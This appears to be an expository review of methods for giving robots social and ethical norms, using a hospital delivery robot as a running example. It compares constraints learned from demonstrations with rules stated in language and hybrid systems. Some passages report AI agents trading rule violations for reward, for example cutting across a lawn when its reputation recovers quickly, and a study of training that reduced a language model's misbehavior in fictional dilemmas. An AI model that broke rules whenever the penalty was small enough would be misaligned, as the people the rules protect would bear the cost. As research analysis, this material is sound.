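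With the porters' records, the size principle has the opposite effect. The records are examples of permitted conduct, so the principle favors the smallest set of permitted steps, which means the widest prohibition. The best-fitting constraint therefore forbids every step that nobody took. A robot could learn a narrow rule from a handful of trips labeled as violations, while a thousand good trips would lead it toward a broad one. But the hospital would have to trust whoever labeled the violations. May makes a similar point about children, who learn mostly from what their parents and society call violations, which aren't always a good guide to ethics.

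### Consent that lasts until someone withdraws it

A constraint does not gain content just by being written as a logical formula. In *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens use a program to look for states that a reward-seeker would visit but the demonstrators seldom did. A small neural network then learns to separate those states from the demonstrated ones, and people can read the result as a formula. In a simple navigation task, the formula was "x < 10.9 and y > 7.6", which overlapped the truly forbidden area by 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. An engineer can check this formula much more easily than the weights of a large network, but it still describes a rectangle because x and y were the program's only features.

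A rule about consent needs words for giving and withdrawing consent, and a way to refer to the past, because a patient's earlier answer may still stand. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) illustrate this with a care robot that should help a patient exactly when her latest signal was consent. At each step, she has a 10% chance of signaling consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it. The robot's state records which signal, if any, she has just given and whether the robot gave care at the previous step.

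A standard inverse reinforcement learner inferred a reward from 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, generated by a program that encoded the rule. In each of 500 trials, the robot that pursued this reward erred on 30% to 70% of steps, either giving care to a patient who had refused it or withholding care from one who wanted it.

Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this to missing history. The patient gives no signal on 80% of steps, so the state on those steps doesn't show what she wants. But in this example, the robot needs no memory beyond its last action. It follows the rule perfectly from the first signal on if it gives care after consent, stops after a withdrawal and otherwise repeats its last action.

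The learner couldn't find this solution because it assigned rewards to the six possible states. The robot's choice affects only whether it has just given care, not which signals the patient sends, so the same action leads to better-rewarded states from all six. Unless the two actions tie, the best policy is always to give care or never to give it, and either will be wrong about half the time. Assigning rewards to combinations of state and action would have been enough here, but not for a delivery robot that passes the patient's door twice a day, because its last move has nothing to do with what she wants.

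Adding the patient's current wishes to the state would solve the problem, but designers would have to know that those wishes matter, as with the patient who changed her mind about the porters. Kasenberg and colleagues think that knowing this in advance is nearly the same as knowing the rule. Designers could instead store the robot's entire history, but then the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not learn from repetition. Another option is norm inference, in which a program works out what to remember while it learns the rule.

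### Searching for a rule in a logical language

Norm inference is a search for a logical statement that explains the demonstrations. Kasenberg and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The care rule is then roughly "always, after consent, give care until she withdraws it, and after a withdrawal, give none until she consents". A standard procedure converts such a formula into a simple device that stores just enough of the past to check whether the robot is following the rule. For the care rule, it stores only the patient's latest signal.

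The program gives higher scores to rules that have short formulas and that the demonstrators follow much better than a robot moving at random would. To measure a violation, it counts how many time steps someone would have to delete from a record for the rest to comply, with later steps counting slightly less. If no porter is ever in an occupied room, the count for "never be in an occupied room" is zero. The record of a robot moving around the ward at random would need many deletions, so the rule scores well. "Never be on the roof" scores nothing if the random robot couldn't get there either, because both counts are zero.

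This comparison lets the program find rules that nobody is tempted to break. A reward-seeker would hardly ever enter the operating theater, but a wandering robot sometimes would, so the porters' absence becomes evidence of a ban. Their absence from the kitchen becomes equally good evidence of a ban there.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested only the reward learner on the care robot. Norm inference could in principle find the care rule, since the language can express it, but they expect the search to take a long time. The designers would also have to supply "consent given" and "consent withdrawn" as facts the robot can detect. They would still need the foresight to see that consent might matter, but they would not need to know how long it lasts.

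In a second experiment, Kasenberg and colleagues applied norm inference to demonstrators that had no norms. Each square of a 4-by-4 grid had a random reward, and the demonstrator collected as much as it could. The program inferred rules anyway, and in many of the 50 trials, a robot that followed them earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. Kasenberg and colleagues count this in favor of their method. They compare it to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting something's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it does. This is a reasonable way to predict behavior. But if the program can find a rule where there is none, finding one that fits the porters is weak evidence that they were following it.

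### Learning from people who share a rule

Evidence about a ward's rules could come from people with different jobs. Nurses enter occupied rooms all day to give care, so records that included both nurses and porters would rule out a simple ban on entering. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, study a learner that can handle such differences. It assumes that everyone around it follows the same rules while pursuing their own interests, though some rules may apply only to people in a certain role.

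In the simulation, agents eat apples from orchards beside a river. The river gradually gets dirty, which slows the apples' regrowth. The learner, a newcomer, starts with 68 candidate rules. Some are prohibitions, such as not moving onto a square with apples in someone else's territory, and others are obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% dirty. The learner watches three experienced agents and estimates, for each candidate, how likely their actions would be if that rule were in force. When an agent passes up apples in another's territory, the learner raises the probability of the rule against taking them.

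When the experienced agents followed five rules, the newcomer had learned 83% of them after 300 steps, counting a rule as learned once its probability reached 95%. But the others followed only 32% of the rules it had learned. A quarter of the way through, this figure had been 47%, so further observation added false rules faster than true ones. For example, the newcomer came to believe that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% dirty. The cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so the newcomer had never seen anyone move then. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions", and the porters' absence from the kitchen would be another.

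The newcomer also made the opposite mistake. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence against the duty, and its average confidence in the rule reached only 40%. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that a better learner would distinguish a rule that people fail to keep from one that doesn't exist. A robot would need to draw the same distinction to understand the hungry porter.

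The learned rules look like real prohibitions because each one classifies conduct as a violation or not. Agents comply, however, because each violation subtracts a penalty from their reward. In the general version of the model, the agent multiplies this penalty by the probability that the rule exists, so a robot with a penalty worth 60 seconds would enter an occupied room to save 40 seconds if it were less than two-thirds sure of the rule. What the rule forbids depends on other people's conduct, but the designers set the penalty, so the form of the rule doesn't show how strict it is.

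Agents can even come to share rules that none of them started with. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together without any experienced agents, the learners tried out possible rules, watched each other and converged on a common set of rules, many of which served no purpose. Delivery robots that learned from one another might similarly each avoid the kitchen for years because the others did.

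### Rules that change with the body

A rule about consent is the same for a porter with a cart and a visitor on foot, but a learned region may differ between them. The region learned from the linen carts also includes the stretch of corridor where a loaded cart can't stop in time. Qadri and colleagues point out that many constraint-learning experiments used machines that could turn or stop almost instantly. For such machines, the places where a breach has become unavoidable are nearly the same as those where it has already happened, so the difference was easy to miss.

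They compare a learned constraint to a value function, which estimates how much reward an agent can still expect from each state. Both save the machine some planning because they reflect where its moves will lead, but both are hard to transfer to a machine that moves differently. A nimbler machine may even have no permitted route left. For example, a constraint learned from slow vehicles might cover the whole width of a passage that a nimble robot could use safely.

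Qadri and colleagues also expect the learned region to rule out too much when a moderately nimble demonstrator teaches a clumsier machine. This shouldn't happen if the demonstrator could make every move the machine can. Wherever the machine can still avoid a breach, the demonstrator could have avoided it with the same moves, so the learned region doesn't rule out anything the machine could do safely.

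As a remedy, they suggest collecting demonstrations from machines that move in different ways, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the region that all the constraints share. They leave this for future work. On the ward, the hospital could record people on foot as well as porters with full and empty carts. Someone on foot can stop at the doorway, so the shared region would shrink to little more than the room.

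These recordings could also help explain the detours. A person on foot can squeeze past the drip stand and has no trolley to wipe. If she walks through the room, it is no longer in the shared region, and the robot can conclude that the porters' detours had to do with their trolleys. If she goes around too, neither the drip stand nor the wiping explains her detour, but she might still be avoiding infection or a complaint.

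Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on how a machine moves. "Uninvited" is one such feature, because a patient can invite in a person, a cart or a robot. But the robot can use it only if the designers include it or someone on the ward can explain to the robot what it means.

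## Rules stated in language for social robots

So far, nobody on the ward has told the robot anything. The charge nurse could tell it, "Never enter an occupied room without consent," which includes the feature missing from a month of routes. If the robot stores the sentence as a statement it can reason with and cite, it has an explicit rule that people can ask about, change or withdraw.

### From a sentence to a plan

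The Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, which the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz runs, has worked on each step from such a sentence to a robot's conduct. In the system that Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent’s Norms and Behaviors*, describe, a person gives rules in ordinary English to a simulated robot that shops for its owner. A parser breaks each sentence into predicates, which are simple statements that can be true or false of something. A second program assembles the predicates into a formula in temporal logic. The nurse's rule would come out roughly as follows:

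for every room r: always not (enter(r) and occupied(r) and not consented(r))

The shopping robot's rule against theft has the same form. The robot must never leave the store holding an item it has not bought. Buying the item lifts the prohibition, as consent does for the ward robot.

The system handles only a small part of English. Each formula contains one "always" or "eventually", and each predicate applies to at most one thing. The predicate consented(r) can therefore record that somebody agreed to let someone into room r, but not who agreed or whom they agreed to let in. A patient who lets in a porter with clean sheets has not necessarily agreed to let in a robot with a camera. The formulas also have no "until", so they cannot express that consent lasts until the patient withdraws it. Designers would have to write separate code to switch consented(r) on and off.

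The planner then looks for the sequence of actions that breaks the rules least. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues send the robot to a store that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot's owner wants both, but the robot has money for only one. The rule against theft outranks the rule to bring home as much as possible, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

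This planner compares plans by counting the things for which a rule fails, regardless of how often it fails for each. On the ward, entering two patients' rooms uninvited would count as two violations, but entering one patient's room uninvited five times on the same trip would count as one. Designers could count entries instead, but nothing in the nurse's sentence requires this, because "never" forbids all five entries without establishing how bad five are compared with one.

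### What the robot can explain

When someone asks the shopping robot why it did not do something, the program constructs the best plan that includes that action and compares it with the one the robot followed. If asked why it did not leave with everything, the robot answers that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules. It can then describe the alternative plan, in which it picks up both items, pays for the watch and walks out, and name the rule that this plan breaks.

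With such a system, a daughter who finds the robot in her mother's room could ask it which rules it broke. If it listed none, she could ask whether it had recorded the room as empty or her mother as consenting. She would then know whether it had failed to detect her mother or had mistaken a wave for consent.

But the robot can give only limited explanations. When asked how the theft would have been worse than coming home without the watch, it replies only that it is worse. Neufeld et al. (2026) distinguish the causal question of why an agent did one thing rather than another from the normative question of why it should. A stored rule provides only one answer to the normative question, which is that the robot should stay out because there is a rule. The formula does not contain the reason for the rule, so the robot would still make noise as it passed a sleeping patient's door.

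Even this much explanation seems to help. Kasenberg and colleagues had 89 people read five written conversations with the shopping robot. One group read the full explanations. A second group read vague ones, which mentioned that there were more important rules but didn't name them. A third group read full explanations that translated the formulas into English almost word for word, such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". People who read the full, natural explanations gave higher ratings for how well they understood what the robot meant and how it made decisions. They also trusted it to obey norms more than readers of the literal version did (p = 0.004), but the difference from the vague version was not quite significant (p = 0.06). People rated their own understanding, and the experiment did not test whether they could predict what the robot would do next.

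The laboratory has since put related abilities into physical robots. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) presents four conversations in which autonomous robots refuse a person's command and explain why. Before obeying, a robot checks whether it can carry out the command, whether the speaker has the authority to give it, and whether it should comply. On the ward, such a robot could refuse a hurried porter who told it to cut through a patient's room.

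The method for answering "why" questions works only when each action has one known result. On a ward, the same action can have different results because patients wake up and nurses move beds. In a poster on their explanation work, Kasenberg and colleagues also say the planner is impractical for nontrivial domains.

### When stated rules conflict

Suppose a hospital tells its robot never to enter a sleeping patient's room and always to deliver medicine on time. If a patient who needs a dose at noon is asleep, the robot must both go in and not go in. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, point out that in standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, one such conflict makes everything obligatory, including throwing the medicine away.

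Their solution lets the robot suspend a rule for one time step, which adds the rule's weight to a running total. Later steps count slightly less. The planner minimizes the expected total. They tested this on a simulated vacuum cleaner with four rules. Keeping the rooms clean had a weight of 1, not talking to people who are speaking 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and preventing injury to people 40,000.

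In one test, the robot found a puddle that would dry up in three steps but would damage the robot if vacuumed. Waiting carried a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, or about 2.97, while vacuuming carried a penalty of 200, so the robot waited. In another test, it found broken glass and had no way to warn anyone. A person had a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step, so leaving the glass for even one step carried an expected penalty of 1 + 0.125 × 40,000, or 5,001. The robot therefore vacuumed up the glass, damaging itself.

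In the last test, the robot could warn the person, who was on the phone. Interrupting the call carried an average penalty of 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor forever carried a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The total of about 104 was less than the penalty of 200 for damaging itself by vacuuming up the glass, so the robot interrupted the call and left the glass. If cleaning had had a weight of 3, the total would have been about 304, and the robot would have vacuumed up the glass.

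These decisions are sensible, and the planner reaches them by adding up penalties. The rules are explicit, but each can be outweighed, even one with a weight of 40,000. A permanently dirty room carries a penalty of 100, so the robot would accept any risk below 0.25% of injuring someone for one step if that were the only way to get the room clean for good. On the ward, a stated rule with a weight of 60 seconds would behave like the penalty a program might have learned from the porters.

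Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, give rules priorities as well as weights. A rule of higher priority overrides any number of rules of lower priority, and weights matter only between rules of the same priority. A large enough weight can have the same effect. If each late delivery has a weight of 1 and the ward has 30 patients, giving uninvited entry to an occupied room a weight of 31 keeps the robot out even if all 30 deliveries are late. But if the hospital adds a second ward with 20 patients, 50 late deliveries outweigh one uninvited entry. Giving the rule against entry a higher priority would keep the robot out regardless of the number of patients, which the designers may not know in advance.

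This is as close as the Tufts planners come to an absolute rule, but it is not a side constraint in Nozick's sense. The planner minimizes violations of the top rule, so with the faulty map, the robot would enter one occupied room to avoid entering two others.

Weighing rules also takes a lot of computing. At every step, the 2017 planner considers keeping or suspending each rule, so each added rule doubles the number of combinations. Four rules give 16 combinations for every ordinary action, and twenty give more than a million. The planner also goes back over the robot's history at each step and recalculates which suspensions would account for it with the smallest penalty. The robot's list of broken rules is therefore a reconstruction and may change as events unfold.

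Someone also has to choose the weights. Scheutz and Little mention that the laboratory has a method for inferring them from the behavior of people who follow the rules. That method would have the same problem as the porters' records, because if nobody ever breaks the top rule, any sufficiently large weight fits their behavior.

### Whether "never" means never

In temporal logic, "always" and "never" are statements about time. The formula for the nurse's rule makes the rule apply at three in the morning as well as at noon, but it does not determine whether saving a life would justify an entry. The designers add the rule's strength separately.

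In the 2019 dialogue system, the speaker's choice of words doesn't affect a rule's strength either. "You mustn't", "you shouldn't" and "you can't" all add the same kind of rule, and each new rule takes priority over the earlier ones. If the nurse told the robot on Monday not to enter uninvited, and a manager told it on Tuesday that it shouldn't be late, the rule against being late would take priority. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that a future version could show the speaker what the robot would do if the new rule had different priorities, and ask which behavior is best.

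A better system might keep more of what the nurse said. As evidence of whether a rule is absolute, her words have one clear advantage over the porters' conduct: people can talk about stakes that never come up. The nurse can say what a porter should do when a patient is bleeding to death, without any porter having to let a patient die.

Even a loosely used word can provide as much evidence as many trips around the patient's room. Suppose that people whose rule is absolute express it with "never" 90% of the time, and that people who would break their rule for a large enough benefit do so 60% of the time. Hearing "never" then favors an absolute rule by only 1.5 to 1. In the maximum entropy model, it would take 164 trips to favor an absolute rule that strongly over a penalty equivalent to 100 seconds, and about 3.6 million to favor it that strongly over one equivalent to 200 seconds. If the nurse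 adds "not even if someone is dying", which half of the first group might say but only 2% of the second, those words alone favor an absolute rule by 25 to 1.

The conclusion depends entirely on the percentages, which are invented. Like many of the students whom Baron and Leshner questioned, the nurse may be calling a rule absolute before she has tried to think of exceptions. She also gives up nothing by saying "never", whereas each porter who took the corridor lost 40 seconds. Hearing her repeat the rule adds little evidence, because if she spoke loosely the first time, she will probably do so again.

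Asking her about particular cases is more useful. It takes only a moment to ask, "Even with blood for an emergency?", and her answer can overturn what "never" suggested. No list of questions or trips covers every possible gain, but she can make a claim about all of them in one sentence. That claim would still be testimony, and its value would depend on how well she knows her own mind.

If the nurse has authority over the robot, her sentence may be laying down a rule instead of reporting one, just as a referee who announces that nobody may enter the pitch makes that the rule. A hospital can likewise make a rule absolute for its robot by deciding that it is, whatever the porters do. Observing the porters can't establish a rule in this way, because they weren't instructing anyone. It remains uncertain whether the nurse would stand by her decision when the first emergency came.

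### Exceptions nobody mentions

The nurse probably would not stand by her rule. A patient who has collapsed can't consent to a robot bringing a defibrillator. A toddler can't consent at all, though a parent can consent for him. A patient with dementia may agree at nine and be frightened by the robot at ten. The nurse didn't mention these cases because a porter would understand them without being told.

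The robot must also recognize consent. Scheutz and Little raise the same problem about theft when they ask how "do not steal" is linked to behavior. In the simulated store, the program always tracks whether the robot has bought the watch, but on the ward, consent may be a nod, a wave or a mumble, so the robot needs a detector, probably one trained on examples.

Even an accurate detector of invitations may let a robot enter many rooms uninvited. Suppose the robot passes 1,000 occupied rooms and 100 of the patients invite it in. The detector notices 95% of the invitations, but it also mistakes 5% of everything else for an invitation. The robot then enters 95 rooms with consent and 45 without, so almost a third of its entries are uninvited, all because of detector errors rather than a decision to break its rule. To limit the robot to one uninvited entry, the number the porters made in their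 thousand trips, the detector would have to be wrong about only 0.11% of the patients who hadn't invited it in. A cruder learned ban on entering any occupied room would lead to fewer uninvited entries, as long as the robot could tell which rooms were occupied.

Some norms are never put into words. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), Scheutz observes that opening an umbrella over his head in a meeting would clearly break a social norm, though it would violate nobody's values. Few people would think to tell a robot about that norm. Porters know how close to a bed they can stand and how long to wait after knocking, but they couldn't give the distance or the time.

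Language models might supply some of what people leave unsaid, since they learn from a great deal of text about how people behave. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested this with everyday tasks such as cleaning, tidying and serving, in which a model has to use a social norm to work out which object a person means. If someone asks for a cup and one of the two cups on the table is dirty, they presumably want the clean one. Even the strongest models struggled to apply norms consistently, especially when the norms were implicit, vague or in conflict. Models have improved quickly, so the result is better evidence about which norms are hard than about how a robot bought today would behave.

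Stated rules can also cause trouble once the robot has broken one. People often add instructions for that case, such as "if you do go in, be quiet". This instruction doesn't affect the choices of a planner that only maximizes the chance of obeying every rule, because after an uninvited entry that chance is zero whether the robot is quiet or not. Weights solve this particular problem, because noise then carries its own penalty. Neufeld, in a doctoral dissertation on reinforcement learning, argues more generally that temporal logic is too limited for reasoning about norms.

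### Correcting a stated rule

A stated rule is much easier to correct than a learned one. In the 2019 dialogue system, a person can withdraw a prohibition by saying "you may" and a duty by saying "you don't have to". She can also say "suppose" and ask what the robot would have done under different rules. If she likes the answer, she says "make it so", and the change takes effect. A nurse could use this to test an exception for emergency blood before it affected any patient. With a learned constraint, she would have to record new trips or ask an engineer to change the features.

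Because the robot is easy to correct, a person in a hurry could talk it out of a rule. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users remove norms, and perhaps making some moral norms impossible to remove. On the ward, the robot would also have to distinguish a patient's consent under the rule ("you may come in") from a manager's repeal of it ("you may go into occupied rooms").

Stated rules also have the advantage that one rule can cover different actions. Arnold and colleagues describe two people who attend to someone in pain, one by calling a nurse and the other by rushing over to hold the person's hand. A program that compares actions would treat these as different, but both people follow the rule "attend to people in pain". A robot with no hands could follow the same rule by calling the nurse.

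The table compares the two approaches as the ward would meet them.

| | Constraint learned from routes | Rule stated in language |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | The routes set a minimum, and the designers choose the rest | The speaker can state it, and the designers turn it into a weight or a priority |
| Scope | Depends on the features and on where the porters had reason to go | Every case the words cover, if the robot can recognize those cases |
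| Reasons | Missing | Missing unless someone states them too |
| Exceptions | Those that came up during the month and that the features can describe | Those that somebody thought to mention |
| Correction | New demonstrations or new features | A sentence from someone with the authority to change the rule |
| Norms people can't articulate | Within reach if people's conduct reveals them | Mostly out of reach |

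### Showing and telling

Experiments on human teaching fit this comparison fairly well. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) had people teach concepts to one another in real time, using either examples or language. In the first experiment, with 416 participants, language conveyed complex concepts better than examples did. In the second, with 568, the researchers hid the objects' features, such as shape and color, from the teacher. This badly impaired teaching by language but not teaching by example. Sumers and colleagues conclude that language works by transmitting an abstract rule directly, while a learner who sees examples has to infer it.

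Words convey abstract features such as "without consent" that routes don't. The porters' routes are probably even less informative than the examples, because the porters weren't trying to teach.

However, an earlier experiment found a drawback to teaching in language. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) used a cooperative teaching game and found that differences in what the teacher and learner perceived harmed explanations more than demonstrations, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. A nurse might see that a patient is embarrassed when a robot detects only a person-shaped object on a bed. If she tells the robot not to go in when the patient is embarrassed, it may not be able to tell what "embarrassed" refers to. It could at least copy her path if she led it around the room instead.

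### Constitutions and reasons

Some robots now use a large language model to choose their actions, and designers can give these robots rules in ordinary text. Google DeepMind calls a set of such rules a robot constitution. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) introduces the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of tests that measure how often a model's judgments of what a robot should do agree with people's. The tests are based partly on photographs of real places and partly on hospitals' reports of injuries. The researchers also had a program write constitutions from such data and then amend the rules to make them more nuanced. With the best of these constitutions, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or a human-written one.

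The program could add an exception whenever a case required one, while human authors had to think of exceptions in advance. This is an advantage of learning from cases, even though the result is a list of sentences. But at 84.3% agreement, the model and people still differ on about one judgment in six. Agreement on individual cases also doesn't show whether the model would follow a rule when much more was at stake.

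Another way to handle unforeseen cases is to teach the reasons along with the rules. The best evidence on this comes from language models, not robots. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) compared ways of training older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehavior to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is a rather different task from acting. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

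We would expect this pattern if training on cases teaches a model what to do in similar cases, while training on reasons also helps it in unfamiliar ones. But the evidence is indirect, because better conduct in new situations does not prove that the model acts for the reasons in its training documents, just as 999 detours did not prove that the porters respected the patient. Even a robot that fully understood why patients need privacy would still have to detect that someone was in the bed.

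### Joining stated and learned rules

Since people can state some norms and only show others, several researchers combine the two. The simplest combination keeps the task as a reward and adds a stated rule that the reward can't outweigh. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) gives the example of a home care robot that should work quickly but respect private spaces. Designers write the rule as a formula with a minimum probability. For the ward, the formula might require a probability of at least 0.99 that, until the robot has delivered the linen, it stays out of occupied rooms it has no consent to enter.

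The program starts with a policy that satisfies the formula. At each state in turn, it switches to the action that earns the most reward among those that keep the probability of satisfying the formula high enough. It stops when no single change helps, so the final policy is guaranteed to obey the rule but may not be the best policy that does. On a six-state map, where the robot needed at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard, the program got stuck on a second-best policy. Adding random changes helped, but even at the best setting it found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

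The robot may not go below the probability the formula requires, however much reward it would gain. But the remaining 1% works like the allowance for breaches in constraint learning, because the robot can use it wherever a shortcut gains the most reward. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that such thresholds can look arbitrary, and reply that engineers often derive them from how often a system's parts fail. Failure rates are a good basis for tolerating breaches caused by a faulty sensor, but they don't justify letting the robot walk in on one patient in a hundred when its sensors are working. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases. Makarova and Abbas also leave conflicts between norms to future work.

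*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines stated rules with learned ones. The stated rules cover safety and law, and the robot can't break them. If it chooses a forbidden action, the system carries out the nearest permitted one instead. A program learns the other rules, which are social norms, from records of people's behavior. The robot may break these, but doing so lowers its reputation, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies any reward it earns. Its reputation recovers as it behaves well, at a speed the designers choose.

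They tested this on a simulated car that had to cross a busy junction. The written rules covered the speed limit, the right of way and not causing accidents. The learned norms were the ordinary range of speeds at each point, taken from simulated human drivers who needed 217 to 225 time steps to cross. With only the written rules, the car crossed in about 150 steps by accelerating very abruptly, which was legal but antisocial. With only the learned norms, it took about 160, because it slowed down like the other drivers but then drove through without giving way. With both, it took about 225, and its driving was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. The simulated drivers sometimes broke the speed limit, but the car with both did not copy this. A written rule about consent would similarly stop the delivery robot from copying the hungry porter.

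In HAVA, breaking a learned norm reduces the agent's reward by an amount that depends on how quickly its reputation recovers, so the agent can still gain by breaking the norm. On a small grid with a lawn that people avoid, walking around the lawn earned 67 points regardless of the recovery speed. When reputation recovered in four steps, cutting across earned 86, so the best policy ignored the norm. When recovery took nine steps, cutting across earned −8. In a driving task at a junction, the car drove like a person only when a full recovery took 45 good actions in a row, a setting Varys and colleagues found by trial and error.

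This division of labor would suit the ward, because the hospital could write down the rule about consent and let the robot learn from the porters how fast to pass a bed and how long to wait after knocking. But HAVA ranks norms by whether they are written down, not by how serious they are. A hospital might never write down the ban on cutting through the operating theater, because every porter already knows it. The robot would then treat the ban as a social norm, and if it drove through during an operation, it could restore its reputation by behaving well for 45 steps.
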